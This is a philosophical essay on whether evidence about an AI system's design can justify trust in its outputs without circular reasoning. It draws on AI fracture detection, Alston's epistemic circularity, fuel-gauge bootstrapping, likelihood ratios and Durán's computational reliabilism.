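# Can Verifying an AI System's Design Justify Trust in Its Outputs Without Circularity?

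## Trusting an answer one cannot check

People increasingly act on AI answers that they cannot check. A common defence is that competent people designed and built the system with care and trained it on good data, so its answers deserve belief. Whether this defence works is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The difficulty is that people often judge a design, and its designers, by how well the finished system performs. The evidence for the design may then rest on the same outputs it is supposed to support.

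Fracture detection is a good test case. Suppose that a woman falls on her hand and goes to an urgent care centre late on a Saturday. The nurse practitioner who looks at the X-ray of her wrist finds no break, but the centre's AI software marks one. A radiologist will not write the definitive report that night, so the staff must decide without it whether to splint the wrist or send her home. Such situations are ordinary. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), an assessment by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England, cites clinical experts who explained that definitive reports can arrive days or weeks late. After two weeks, new bone may have formed around a broken wrist, and the patient may need a different operation. UK regulations require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, so the nurse practitioner must decide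 how much weight to give the software's finding.

She could check this output by ordering a CT scan or finding a radiologist on shift. She could rely on the software's track record, meaning the results of past checks on its outputs. Or she could rely on design evidence, which is evidence about how developers specified, built and trained the system, or about its internal workings, obtained without checking its answers. The scan and the track record are both output evidence because both come from checking answers, but only the scan is of her patient's wrist. To apply either the track record or design evidence to her patient, she needs a claim about reliability, the system's tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases.

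The stated range matters because a track record applies to the version and setting in which the software was tested. NICE cites Duron and colleagues (2021), who found that emergency physicians detected 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with a product called BoneView. In another study, radiologists using a different product went from 92% to 95%. These figures are for clinicians working with the software, and none of the studies took place in a UK urgent care setting. One manufacturer, AZmed, objected to a poor result for its product Rayvolve, saying that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The objection may be fair, but it applies equally to good results from outdated versions.

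People cannot always check a system's outputs, and lack of time is only the most obvious reason. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. The studies that NICE reviewed needed a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for scoring, and NICE based its own on the interpretation of a consultant radiologist or reporting radiographer. Experts sometimes misread X-rays, so a score against their readings measures agreement with experts. A later scan can settle some disputed fractures, but a climate projection for the year 2100 has no known correct answer to compare it with. The system may also be better than the people who check it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) wrote that science already had "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and he used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can evaluate methods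 that exceed their own abilities. If fracture software marks a hairline break that every radiologist on a panel has missed, the panel will count it as a false alarm. As the software improves beyond the panel, a growing share of its recorded errors will be the panel's mistakes.

### The suspected circle

When users can check few of a system's outputs, they have to rely more on evidence about its design. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that opaque training data gives users good reason not to defer to a system, just as a poor track record does. But a user who turns to design may end up having to rely on the outputs again.

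1. The nurse practitioner trusts the output because the software's design is sound.
2. She takes the design to be sound because the designers are competent.
3. She takes the designers to be competent because their systems perform well.
4. She takes the systems to perform well because somebody took their outputs to be right.

Philosophers, following William Alston, call this reasoning epistemically circular because it supports a source's reliability with premises that one is justified in accepting only if that source is reliable. In practice, no one person is likely to have all four steps in mind. The nurse practitioner relies on the hospital that bought the software, the hospital relies on an assessment, and the assessors rely on a study whose scoring few of them watched. Each may assume that someone else did the independent check.

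Something like the fourth step has happened in practice. NICE drew accuracy figures for three products from a study by Bousson and colleagues (2023), in which the reference standard included the AI results. Where the software's mistakes carried over into the standard, they would have counted as correct answers. The study could still have caught errors, because the AI results were only part of the standard. But NICE's committee judged the accuracy figures uncertain, and it listed the inclusion of AI results in the standard among several weaknesses in the study designs.

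An argument from a system's design need not be circular if it includes independent evidence that the system is reliable. Such evidence must be likely to have come out differently had the system been unreliable, and a person must be able to accept it without assuming that the system is reliable. For example, somebody may have compared the designers' earlier systems with CT scans, or examined the training data and found it well chosen. Whether a given argument includes independent evidence is a factual question about where its evidence came from.

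### What counts as the design

The design of a hand-written program is largely a set of instructions that people chose, and when the program fails, investigators can often find the instruction responsible. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software modules from the earlier Ariane 4. One piece of code, which had worked properly on Ariane 4, converted the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that limit. Someone who read the code and knew how the new rocket would fly could have predicted the failure before the launch.

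To build a network that detects broken wrists, developers choose its architecture, collect X-rays that human readers have labelled, and write a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. The developers make these choices explicitly, but the training procedure produces the rule that the finished network follows, and that rule may surprise them. Durán mentions a well-known image classifier for huskies and wolves that relied on snow in the background instead of the animals' features. He also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who said that when deep learning goes wrong "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

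"Design" therefore covers more for a trained network than for a conventional program, but a reader can infer less about behaviour from it. It includes the choice of training data, the labels, the training procedure and whatever an inspector can learn from the weights. Training is also a long series of output checks, so a single training record can contain both design evidence (the list of X-rays) and output evidence (the final score). Clinical experts told NICE that the data behind the fracture products may under-represent minority groups and people of low socioeconomic status, and that accuracy may be lower for them. That warning doesn't require checking any of these products' answers. It does rely on researchers having learned, by checking other systems' outputs, that networks tend to do worse on patients unlike those in their training data.

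"Verifying a design" can refer to either of two checks that engineers distinguish. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, an explicit statement of what the system must do. Validation checks that the system, or the specification itself, suits the intended use. Durán holds that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have detected the Ariane fault, but that depends on the specification. A check against Ariane 4's range of velocities would presumably have passed, and only a specification that stated Ariane 5's velocities would have exposed the overflow. Recognising that the new rocket needed a new specification is part of validation. Fracture software has a different problem, because nobody can restate "mark every fracture and nothing else" as an exact condition on the pixels of an image. Checking the software against that specification therefore requires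 X-rays for which somebody already knows the correct answer.

The remaining term is opacity, which Humphreys defined for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t just in case X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and what counts as relevant can vary too. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. The definition also applies beyond AI. People write the equations behind a simulation, but the computation is too fast and too long for anyone to follow. A trained network adds a further obstacle, because a person who followed every multiplication might still not see why their sum indicates a fracture. In both cases, the nurse practitioner cannot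 know all the steps that matter to the output's correctness. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls scientists' reliance on such systems "blind". Scientists normally manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can take responsibility for their work, which software cannot do.

### Whether the belief is justified

Blind reliance may still be justified, depending on what justification requires. Under Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, from his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", it depends on how a belief was formed. In the simplest version, as Beddor gives it in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, as good eyesight does but wishful thinking does not. Goldman left the required proportion of truths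 vague; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places it well above one half but allows it to fall short of 100%, so a justified belief can be false. For inference, Goldman had a separate rule, under which a conclusion is justified if the premises are justified and the reasoning is of a kind that usually leads from truths to truths. The wrist case can fall under either rule. If the nurse practitioner simply accepts the software's readings, as she accepts a thermometer's, and this habit mostly gives her true beliefs, then her belief is justified even if she knows nothing about the software's design. If she infers from the developers' skill that the wrist is broken, the rule for inference applies, and her premise about the developers needs its own justification. Reliabilism thus makes the argument from design unnecessary for some users but does not repair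 it for those who rely on it. Durán's computational reliabilism adapts the theory to algorithms and concerns what indicates that an algorithm is reliable.

A second body of theory concerns testimony, or what people learn from the word of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has some reason for doubt. Critics of reductionism raise an objection that closely resembles the four-step circle. If I rely on Bill to confirm that Alice speaks the truth, and on Carly to confirm Bill, I must eventually return to Alice or go on for ever. The objection works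 best against the demand to show that testimony in general is reliable. A hearer who only wants to know whether one friend is reliable on one topic can check for herself, for example by visiting to see the new puppy the friend reported. A hospital that compares a sample of the software's readings with later scans does much the same. The non-reductionist's default trust is harder to extend to software, because one traditional defence of it appeals to a human disposition to tell the truth, and software may not be a speaker at all. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) finds that present AI has some features of scientific instruments and some of experts.

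These disagreements rest on an older one about whether a believer must have access to whatever justifies her belief. Clayton Littlejohn's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, describes internalists as holding that two people who are alike internally are justified in believing the same things. Externalists, including process reliabilists, deny this. Some internalists take "internal" to mean the believer's mental life, others only what she can reach by reflection. Laurence BonJour's case against externalism features Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has the power or that such a power exists. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because nothing supports it from Norman's own point of view. Some externalists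 reply that it is justified, and point to people who correctly sense a host's racism from cues they could never name. Others accept BonJour's verdict and add an internal condition to the external one. A clinician using fracture software is in Norman's position if the software is reliable but she has no reason to think so. For an externalist, a sound design can help justify her belief simply by making the software reliable, whereas an internalist will want her to have some evidence that it is reliable. In practice, institutions that must choose between products have little choice but to ask for evidence, as the internalist does. NICE allowed four products into use while their makers gathered more evidence, and confined a fifth, qMSK, to research. It had found no study that compared clinicians' readings with and without qMSK, though qMSK might have been as reliable as the others.

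## When an argument for reliability is circular

Evidence offered for a system's reliability may already assume that the system is reliable. In the most obvious case, the argument's conclusion is one of its premises, as in "the software is reliable, therefore the software is reliable". Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this logical circularity. The argument is valid, but anyone justified in accepting the premise doesn't need the argument. A reader can detect this fault from the wording alone. Epistemic circularity is harder to spot because the conclusion is not among the premises, so the reader has to ask how the person making the argument came to accept them.

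### Checking eyesight with eyesight

Alston's main example is sense perception. Suppose a researcher collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. She checks each belief, finds that 97% are true, and infers that sense perception is reliable. Her premises don't include this conclusion. But to check the belief about the goldfinch, she must look out the window, ask someone else to look, or examine a photograph, and all of these depend on sense perception.

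Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception are also circular. One is that perception helps people predict and control events, and another is that independent observers usually agree about what they perceive. Both rely on perception, because people find out that a prediction came true by looking and that others agree by listening to them. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

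He nevertheless thinks that a circular track-record argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her if it looks that way and she has no strong reason for doubt. Then she takes the reliability of her eyesight for granted in practice, but she does not first need a justified belief that it is reliable. The premises of her track-record argument can therefore be justified before its conclusion is, and she can justify the conclusion by induction from them.

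Alston defends the principle with a regress argument. An objector may say that the look of the tree is not enough, and that the person seeing it also needs a justified belief that such looks are a good guide. But the look and that belief together are just a more demanding condition, and the objector could ask for a further belief about that one. At some point a condition must be enough without a belief about it, and Alston sees no reason to deny that the look of the tree is.

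Even so, the argument cannot persuade someone who doubts her eyesight, because she will also doubt the premises. Alston described another weakness in a 1993 book, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes. A crystal-ball gazer can argue in the same way. She gazes, forms a belief, gazes again to check it, and records a success. If crystal balls were reliable, her premises and conclusion would be justified. The same conditional holds for any source, however bad, and Alston said that to offer it is "to offer a stone instead of bread". *Epistemic Circularity* calls this puzzling, because Alston had already granted that circular arguments can justify. It suggests that he had two senses of "showing" in mind: having a good argument with justified premises, and convincing somebody who doubts the conclusion. A hospital choosing between fracture products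 needs an argument that separates good products from bad ones, and the maker of any product could offer this one.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Nobody can do without the senses, so perhaps some circularity about them is unavoidable. Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 concerns an instrument that its owner could easily check. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no reason to believe that it works and none to believe that it doesn't. She looks at the dial and reasons as follows, in the version given by Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*:

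1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "full".
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.
4. After many repetitions: the reading has matched the contents every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne can see what the gauge reads, but the gauge is her only ground for believing that the tank is full. She has never checked the tank with a dipstick, yet she ends up with a flawless track record for the gauge. This is bootstrapping, which means building a track record for a source by using that source to confirm its own outputs. A nurse practitioner would be doing the same if she recorded a success each time the fracture software marked a break and she believed it, without ever following up with the patient.

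Under simple process reliabilism, every step seems justified. Reading a dial is a reliable process, and so is believing this gauge, because it in fact works. Deduction leads from truths to truths, and induction from a long record usually does. Roxanne's final belief should therefore be justified, but almost everybody thinks it isn't. Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false. Richard Fumerton had already drawn the same conclusion in 1995 from the use of perception to show that perception is reliable, which he called "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

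Alston's point about persuasion does not explain the problem here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so Roxanne has nobody to convince. She lacks knowledge at the start and seems to have gained none by the end.

### The problem of easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) describes reliabilists as accepting such "basic knowledge", but some of their rivals accept it too. An evidentialist, who holds that knowledge depends on evidence, may allow that Roxanne knows the tank is full on the evidence of the dial, without knowing that the dial is a good indicator. She can then collect such pieces of knowledge and infer that the gauge works.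 Cohen objects that this makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get.

The obvious remedy is to require that a person know a source is reliable before she learns anything from it. Requiring only that she know it by the time she learns from the source would be too weak. Coherentists hold that beliefs become justified together, as parts of a coherent system, so they could grant that Roxanne comes to know the tank's level and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, even though she has done no more work to find out either.

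Requiring prior knowledge creates its own problem, which the ancient sceptics knew as the problem of the criterion. If people must know that a source is reliable before they can accept its outputs, and must know that some outputs are true before they can judge its reliability, they can never begin. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes this problem for perception, where each requirement looks reasonable by itself but together they make justification impossible. The problem is far less serious for a fuel gauge, because Roxanne can learn about the tank in other ways. Similarly, a hospital can learn about wrists from CT scans.

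### Trusting a source and asking it about itself

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) accepts the strict requirement for gauges and other people. On his view, a person is justified in trusting such a source only if she already has justification to believe it is reliable. Roxanne therefore goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the tank is full, and her later steps are faulty only because they depend on that belief.

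Barnett argues that if Roxanne may believe the daily readings, she may also conclude that her gauge works. Suppose that the gauge has five possible readings and that a broken gauge picks one at random. It would be right ten days running about once in 9.8 million attempts. If Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge has been right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it works. Small risks of error add up, so a person can reasonably believe every sentence in a long book and still expect a mistake somewhere. One might reply that Roxanne is likewise justified in believing each reading but not all ten together. Barnett answers that ten readings are too few for this, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time will get all ten right about 99% of the time.

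Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, which is accepting a source's own statement that it is reliable. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether the stranger is a knight, hears "yes", and believes it. This is a poor way to learn whether a stranger is reliable, but a fool might have answered "no", whereas Roxanne was bound to record a success whatever the dial read.

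Self-verification can therefore provide a little evidence. Barnett's Carol visits a similar island that has only knights and fools, and she thinks a stranger equally likely to be either. A knight is certain to say that he is a knight, and a fool has a 50% chance of saying so. When the stranger says it, the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3:

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

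If he had instead told Carol that some other islander was a knight, she should have been 3/4 confident that this was true. The difference arises because a fool who is wrong about someone else may call a knight a fool or a fool a knight, while a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight. False claims to be a knight are therefore relatively common.

Even this modest gain disappears if Carol's stranger may also be a knave and she gives each type a probability of 1/3. A knave will say he is a knight, because that is the wrong answer. After hearing the stranger say this, Carol should give knights and knaves 2/5 each and fools 1/5. She should expect his next answer to be right half the time, as before. A fracture program that displays the same assurance of accuracy beside every reading offers no evidence either, since an unreliable program could display the same words.

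### Replies on behalf of reliabilism

Reliabilists can either accept bootstrapping and argue that it is less bad than it looks, or deny that their theory permits it, as Briesen recommends. People can apply Roxanne's method as a whole to any source. It leads them to conclude that a gauge is reliable whether or not the gauge works, so it often produces false beliefs. If the method is unreliable, her final belief is unjustified by the reliabilist's own standard.

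Vogel anticipated this reply with three objections. One is that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, and reliabilists have no principled way to choose the type whose reliability counts. Briesen agrees but points out that reliabilists face this "generality problem" in every case. When Smith recognises a maple through her office window, she is identifying a tree by its visible features, which people do well. She is also classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds unreliable. A theory that can choose the right type in Smith's case should be able to do so in Roxanne's.

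Vogel also objected that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic, so they would lose a main attraction of their theory if they condemned such reasoning. Briesen replies that reliabilists can hold, without a circular argument, that ordinary beliefs are justified because reliable processes produce them. They may need a circular argument to show that these beliefs are justified, but Briesen is willing to give up that aim.

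The remaining objection is that every step in Roxanne's reasoning looks reliable, so it is unclear where the reasoning becomes unreliable. Jonathan Weisberg (2010) locates the problem in the final induction, which breaks a rule he calls "No Feedback". Roughly, conclusions drawn from some data cannot support a further claim more strongly than the data themselves do. Roxanne's data are the readings on the dial. A list such as "full, three-quarters, half" does not by itself make it probable that the gauge works, and first turning the list into beliefs about the tank does not change that.

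Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's ban is too broad. They argue that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to protect reliabilism. Bondy, by contrast, holds in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that epistemically circular arguments never justify their conclusions, because people could use them to support trusting crystal balls and tea leaves. These authors disagree about which step fails and how general the prohibition should be. A hospital doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because both Barnett's diagnosis and Weisberg's imply that Roxanne's log gives her no reason to trust the gauge.

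### What a dipstick adds

We can use probability to state precisely how a circular argument differs from a real check. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the gauge works divided by its probability if the gauge is broken. Multiplying the prior odds that the gauge works by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose Roxanne starts with even odds that the gauge works. She forms ten beliefs about the tank by reading the gauge, then records that each belief agrees with the gauge. These agreements were certain whether or not the gauge works, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does any number of them together. Her probability that the gauge works should therefore stay at 50%.

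Now suppose that she uses a dipstick. She occasionally misreads it, so it matches a working gauge only 95% of the time, and it matches a broken gauge 25% of the time by luck. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others. Each match has a ratio of 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and three matches have a ratio of 3.8³, or about 55. A mismatch has a ratio of 0.05/0.75, or 1/15.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the gauge works, from even odds |
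|---|---|---|
| Ten agreements with beliefs taken from the gauge | 1 | 50% |
| One dipstick match | 3.8 | 79% |
| Two dipstick matches | 14.4 | 94% |
| Three dipstick matches | 54.9 | 98% |
| Three dipstick matches and one mismatch | 3.7 | 79% |

A single mismatch cancels most of the support from three matches. Roxanne's first method could not provide any support because it could never have produced a mismatch.

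Multiplying the ratios assumes that a broken gauge could fail each check independently of the others. If the needle is stuck at "full" and Roxanne tests it three times on a full tank, the reading will probably match every time. She should test it at several fuel levels, just as a hospital that intends to use fracture software on both children and adults should test it on both.

### A two-part test of independence

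Roxanne's log goes wrong in a different way depending on how one describes it. She may offer it as a record that the gauge agreed with her beliefs. Anyone can accept that without trusting the gauge, but it would have been true of a broken gauge as well. Or she may offer it as a record that the gauge agreed with the tank. That would be excellent evidence, since a broken gauge would almost never manage it ten times in a row, but nobody can accept the record without first trusting the gauge. The earlier definition of independent evidence rules out both faults, and it yields a test with two questions:

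1. Would the evidence probably have been different if the system were unreliable?
2. Could a person accept the evidence without presupposing that the system is reliable?

The dipstick passes on both counts, because a broken gauge would usually have given a different reading, and Roxanne can read the dipstick without consulting the gauge. The first question is a matter of degree, which the likelihood ratio measures. The second is about where the evidence came from, so answering it may take some investigation.

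In the four-step argument from the previous section, the nurse practitioner trusts the software's reading of the wrist because its design is sound. An inspector can examine the training X-rays without assuming that the finished software reads wrists correctly. But a favourable inspection is weak evidence if many unreliable products would also have passed it. The inspector would probably notice mislabelled images, but a network can learn a bad rule from correctly labelled ones.

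She believes that the design is sound because the designers are competent. Competent people produce sound designs more often than incompetent people do, so this is some evidence, but it is rather weak, since the Ariane engineers were presumably competent too. She can accept that the designers are competent without presupposing that the software is reliable, as long as her reason is something like their training or the products they built earlier.

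If she trusts the designers because their systems perform well, it matters which systems she means. Good results from an earlier product, checked against CT scans, do not presuppose anything about the new one. Good results from the new product may also be sound evidence, but they support its reliability directly. Using them to argue that the designers are trustworthy, and therefore that the product is reliable, adds nothing and risks counting the same results twice.

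Whether the argument is circular depends on how the developers decided that the outputs were right. If they compared the outputs with CT scans, they had an independent check, like a dipstick for a fuel gauge, and the argument isn't circular. If they simply assumed the outputs were right, they repeated Roxanne's mistake, and care in the other steps can't make up for it. The fracture study whose reference standard included AI results falls between these two cases.

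Such mixing can badly weaken a test without making it worthless, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a good product agrees with an independent panel on 95% of X-rays and a poor one on 75%. If a product agrees on 20 X-rays in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being good is about 113. Now suppose that the panel copies the software's reading on a random half of the X-rays and judges the rest for itself. The rates of agreement rise to 97.5% and 87.5%, and the ratio for 20 agreements in a row falls to about 9. If the panel copies every reading, the ratio is 1, and agreement no longer helps to distinguish a good product from a poor one.

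### How far independence must go

The dipstick is also a source, so somebody could ask Roxanne why she trusts it. She might test it by pouring a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank, but then she relies on the measuring jug, and on her eyesight throughout. Durán raises a similar objection to attempts to justify trust in an algorithm by making it transparent. Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs.

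Alston considers a person who tries to leave nothing unchecked. She would have to show that each of her premises was justified, then do the same for the premises she used to show it, and so on. He calls a belief that survives this process "fully reflectively justified" and argues that no belief can be, because human beings have only a limited number of sources of belief and she would soon return to one she had already used. He compares justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can make any particular belief as secure as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that one, without end. He denies that scepticism follows, because a belief can be justified even if nobody has completed such a demonstration.

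Steup (2013) argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory. If that kind of circularity were always vicious, he says, nobody could give a cogent argument for the reliability of anything, including a car. A demand for total independence would therefore rule out evidence from a dipstick as well as from a crystal ball, so it would not help anyone choose a product.

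A more sensible demand is that the check should not depend on the particular system being checked. Roxanne needs her eyes to read both the gauge and the dipstick, but no ordinary fault of eyesight would make a broken gauge keep agreeing with a dipstick. Barnett suggests that people may rely on their own perception and reasoning without first verifying them, but must verify external sources such as gauges before relying on them. He defends this view in other work, and in this paper he only sketches how it might help to answer the sceptic. If this view is right, the regress of checks can end with a person's own faculties, but fracture software still needs evidence in its favour because it is an external source.

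The check does not have to be very accurate either. If Roxanne is so clumsy with the dipstick that it matches a working gauge only 60% of the time, three matches still raise the probability that the gauge works from 50% to about 93%. An error that the check shares with the system is a bigger problem. If she always parks on the same slope, the fuel may collect at one end of the tank and make both the float and the dipstick read wrong. Radiologists and fracture software can share errors too, since both work from the same X-ray and the software may have learned from radiologists' labels. A CT scan is a better check on the software than another radiologist's opinion, because it can reveal a break that the X-ray does not show.

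Steup's more positive claim is useful for systems where no such check is easily available. He agrees that it is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to call a witness reliable just because he says so. But he thinks a person with a rich body of testimony from one witness can use it critically to judge how reliable that witness is. One way is to look for contradictions, since an unreliable witness will often contradict himself. A listener can notice this without believing anything the witness says, so the evidence passes both parts of the test. A hospital could likewise give fracture software an image of a wrist and a mirrored copy, and see whether the readings agree. Frequent disagreement would count heavily against the software. Agreement would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a network that had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, as the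 husky classifier relied on snow, could make the same mistake on both images.

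## Reliabilist accounts of justified belief in AI outputs

Someone who knows how to judge evidence of a system's reliability still needs to know what evidence to look for. Process reliabilism gives little guidance on this, because it requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can tell. Juan Durán's computational reliabilism adds an account of what counts as a sign that an algorithm is reliable.

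Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. He uses "true" loosely, to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. He also requires developers to have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm using reliability indicators, which are methods, metrics or practices that count in favour of its reliability. Durán contrasts his theory with the view that people justify an output by showing how the algorithm produced it, for example by using a program called LIME to pick out "sneeze" and "headache" as the symptoms behind a prediction of flu.

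Durán follows Alston in treating reliability as a propensity and not merely a track record. On this view, a reliable instrument would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases if those cases arose. Suppose two fracture programs have each read 200 wrist X-rays correctly. One responds to breaks in the bone. The other responds to a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on images from the trauma unit, and it will fail when the hospital replaces the scanner. The two programs have the same track record but different propensities. Durán says that nothing in his chapter depends on the choice between propensities and frequencies, but the choice matters when assessing evidence about a program's design. If reliability concerns cases that have not yet arisen, a record of past cases cannot establish it alone, and facts about how a program works may help to predict what it will do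 next.

### Three types of indicator

Durán's first type of indicator concerns technical performance. For example, developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. This comparison is output evidence, but Durán also includes the choice of architecture and the rules for collecting data, which are design evidence. Indicators can also count against a system, as with Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing a catastrophe.

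The second type concerns scientific practice, including whether developers built accepted knowledge of the subject into the algorithm. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and data for useful drugs. A team led by Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system's graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs showed how baricitinib might interfere with the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a second system that suggests the same drug by analyzing data, with no such knowledge built in. He thinks researchers should not believe this system's suggestion until they relate it to what is known about the disease and run clinical trials.

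Social assessment is the third type. After Richardson's team announced its finding, Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in immunodeficient patients. Richardson's team largely agreed, and the debate helped establish which patients the suggestion was sound for. Such scrutiny can also expose a misunderstanding about what a program predicts. Caruana and colleagues described a network that rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received, while physicians expected a prediction that assumed everyone received the same care.

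Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. He does not rank or weight the indicators, and he says their importance varies with setting and purpose. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about a fracture product and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough to use.

### A network that sorted faces

Durán's main example of good performance without justification is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954.

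This score is the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It is the probability that the network would rank a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group. Durán reads it as about 95% of photographs correctly classified, but accuracy also depends on the cut-off between the two labels. A network with a score this high can usually achieve high accuracy too.

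Wu and Zhang then retrained the network on the same photographs with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. This was a sensible control. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so a high score would have exposed a fault in the test, such as using the same photographs for training and testing. The low score suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two groups of photographs, but it does not identify that difference. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting, angle and clothing, but if people in one group had smiled more often, the network could have used their smiles, and the control would have given the same result.

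Durán argues that the network's outputs don't justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurately it sorts photographs. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on disputed theories about the social and psychological sources of crime, and Wu and Zhang built none of this into the network. He also warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well but misdescribed how they move.

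The comparison with Ptolemy is awkward for a reliabilist because an astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to predict the position of Mars formed mostly true beliefs, which reliabilism should count as justified. The problem was limited to his beliefs about why Mars moved as it did. By the same reasoning, if Wu and Zhang's network really did identify criminals 95% of the time, it would not matter to a simple reliabilist that the network encoded no knowledge of criminology.

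A better objection is that the network's score concerns a different belief. It shows how well the network separated two groups of photographs, with records of convictions and wanted notices as the standard. A wrongly convicted person counted as a correct "criminal", and an undetected thief as a correct "non-criminal". The mix of people matters too. Suppose, generously, that the network is right about 95% of each group. About four in ten people in the sample belonged to the "criminal" group, so about 93% of its "criminal" labels there would be correct. Now suppose that the police use it in a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to that group. It labels 950 of them "criminal", along with 4,950 of the other 99,000, so the share of correct "criminal" labels is:

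950 / (950 + 4,950) ≈ 16%

The network still classifies 95% of the city's residents correctly, but about five in six of the people it labels "criminal" are not criminals. A reliabilist can therefore judge beliefs based on that label unjustified without relying on criminology.

### Are a network's own functions circular evidence?

Durán also argues that when Wu and Zhang cite the network's accuracy, they rely on the inner functions that produced its outputs, and that justifying outputs by those same functions is "epistemically circular". This confuses the network's inner functions with its accuracy score, which is a different kind of evidence. Wu and Zhang obtained the score by comparing the outputs with labels, much as Roxanne might compare her fuel gauge with a dipstick. The labels may have been a poor standard for criminality, but they came from a source other than the network.

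Suppose instead that someone cites a function, saying that the network labelled a man "criminal" because of the curve of his mouth. An inspector could establish this without presupposing that the network is reliable, so citing it is not epistemically circular in Alston's sense. But it fails the other part of the independence test, because an unreliable network's outputs also come from its functions. Like an account of the mechanism behind a broken fuel gauge's readings, the explanation shows how the output arose but leaves open whether it is true.

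Real circularity would arise at the next step, if the only reason to think that mouths reveal criminality were that the network uses them. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". If only the network's classifications supported this law, citing it to defend the network would repeat Roxanne's mistake.

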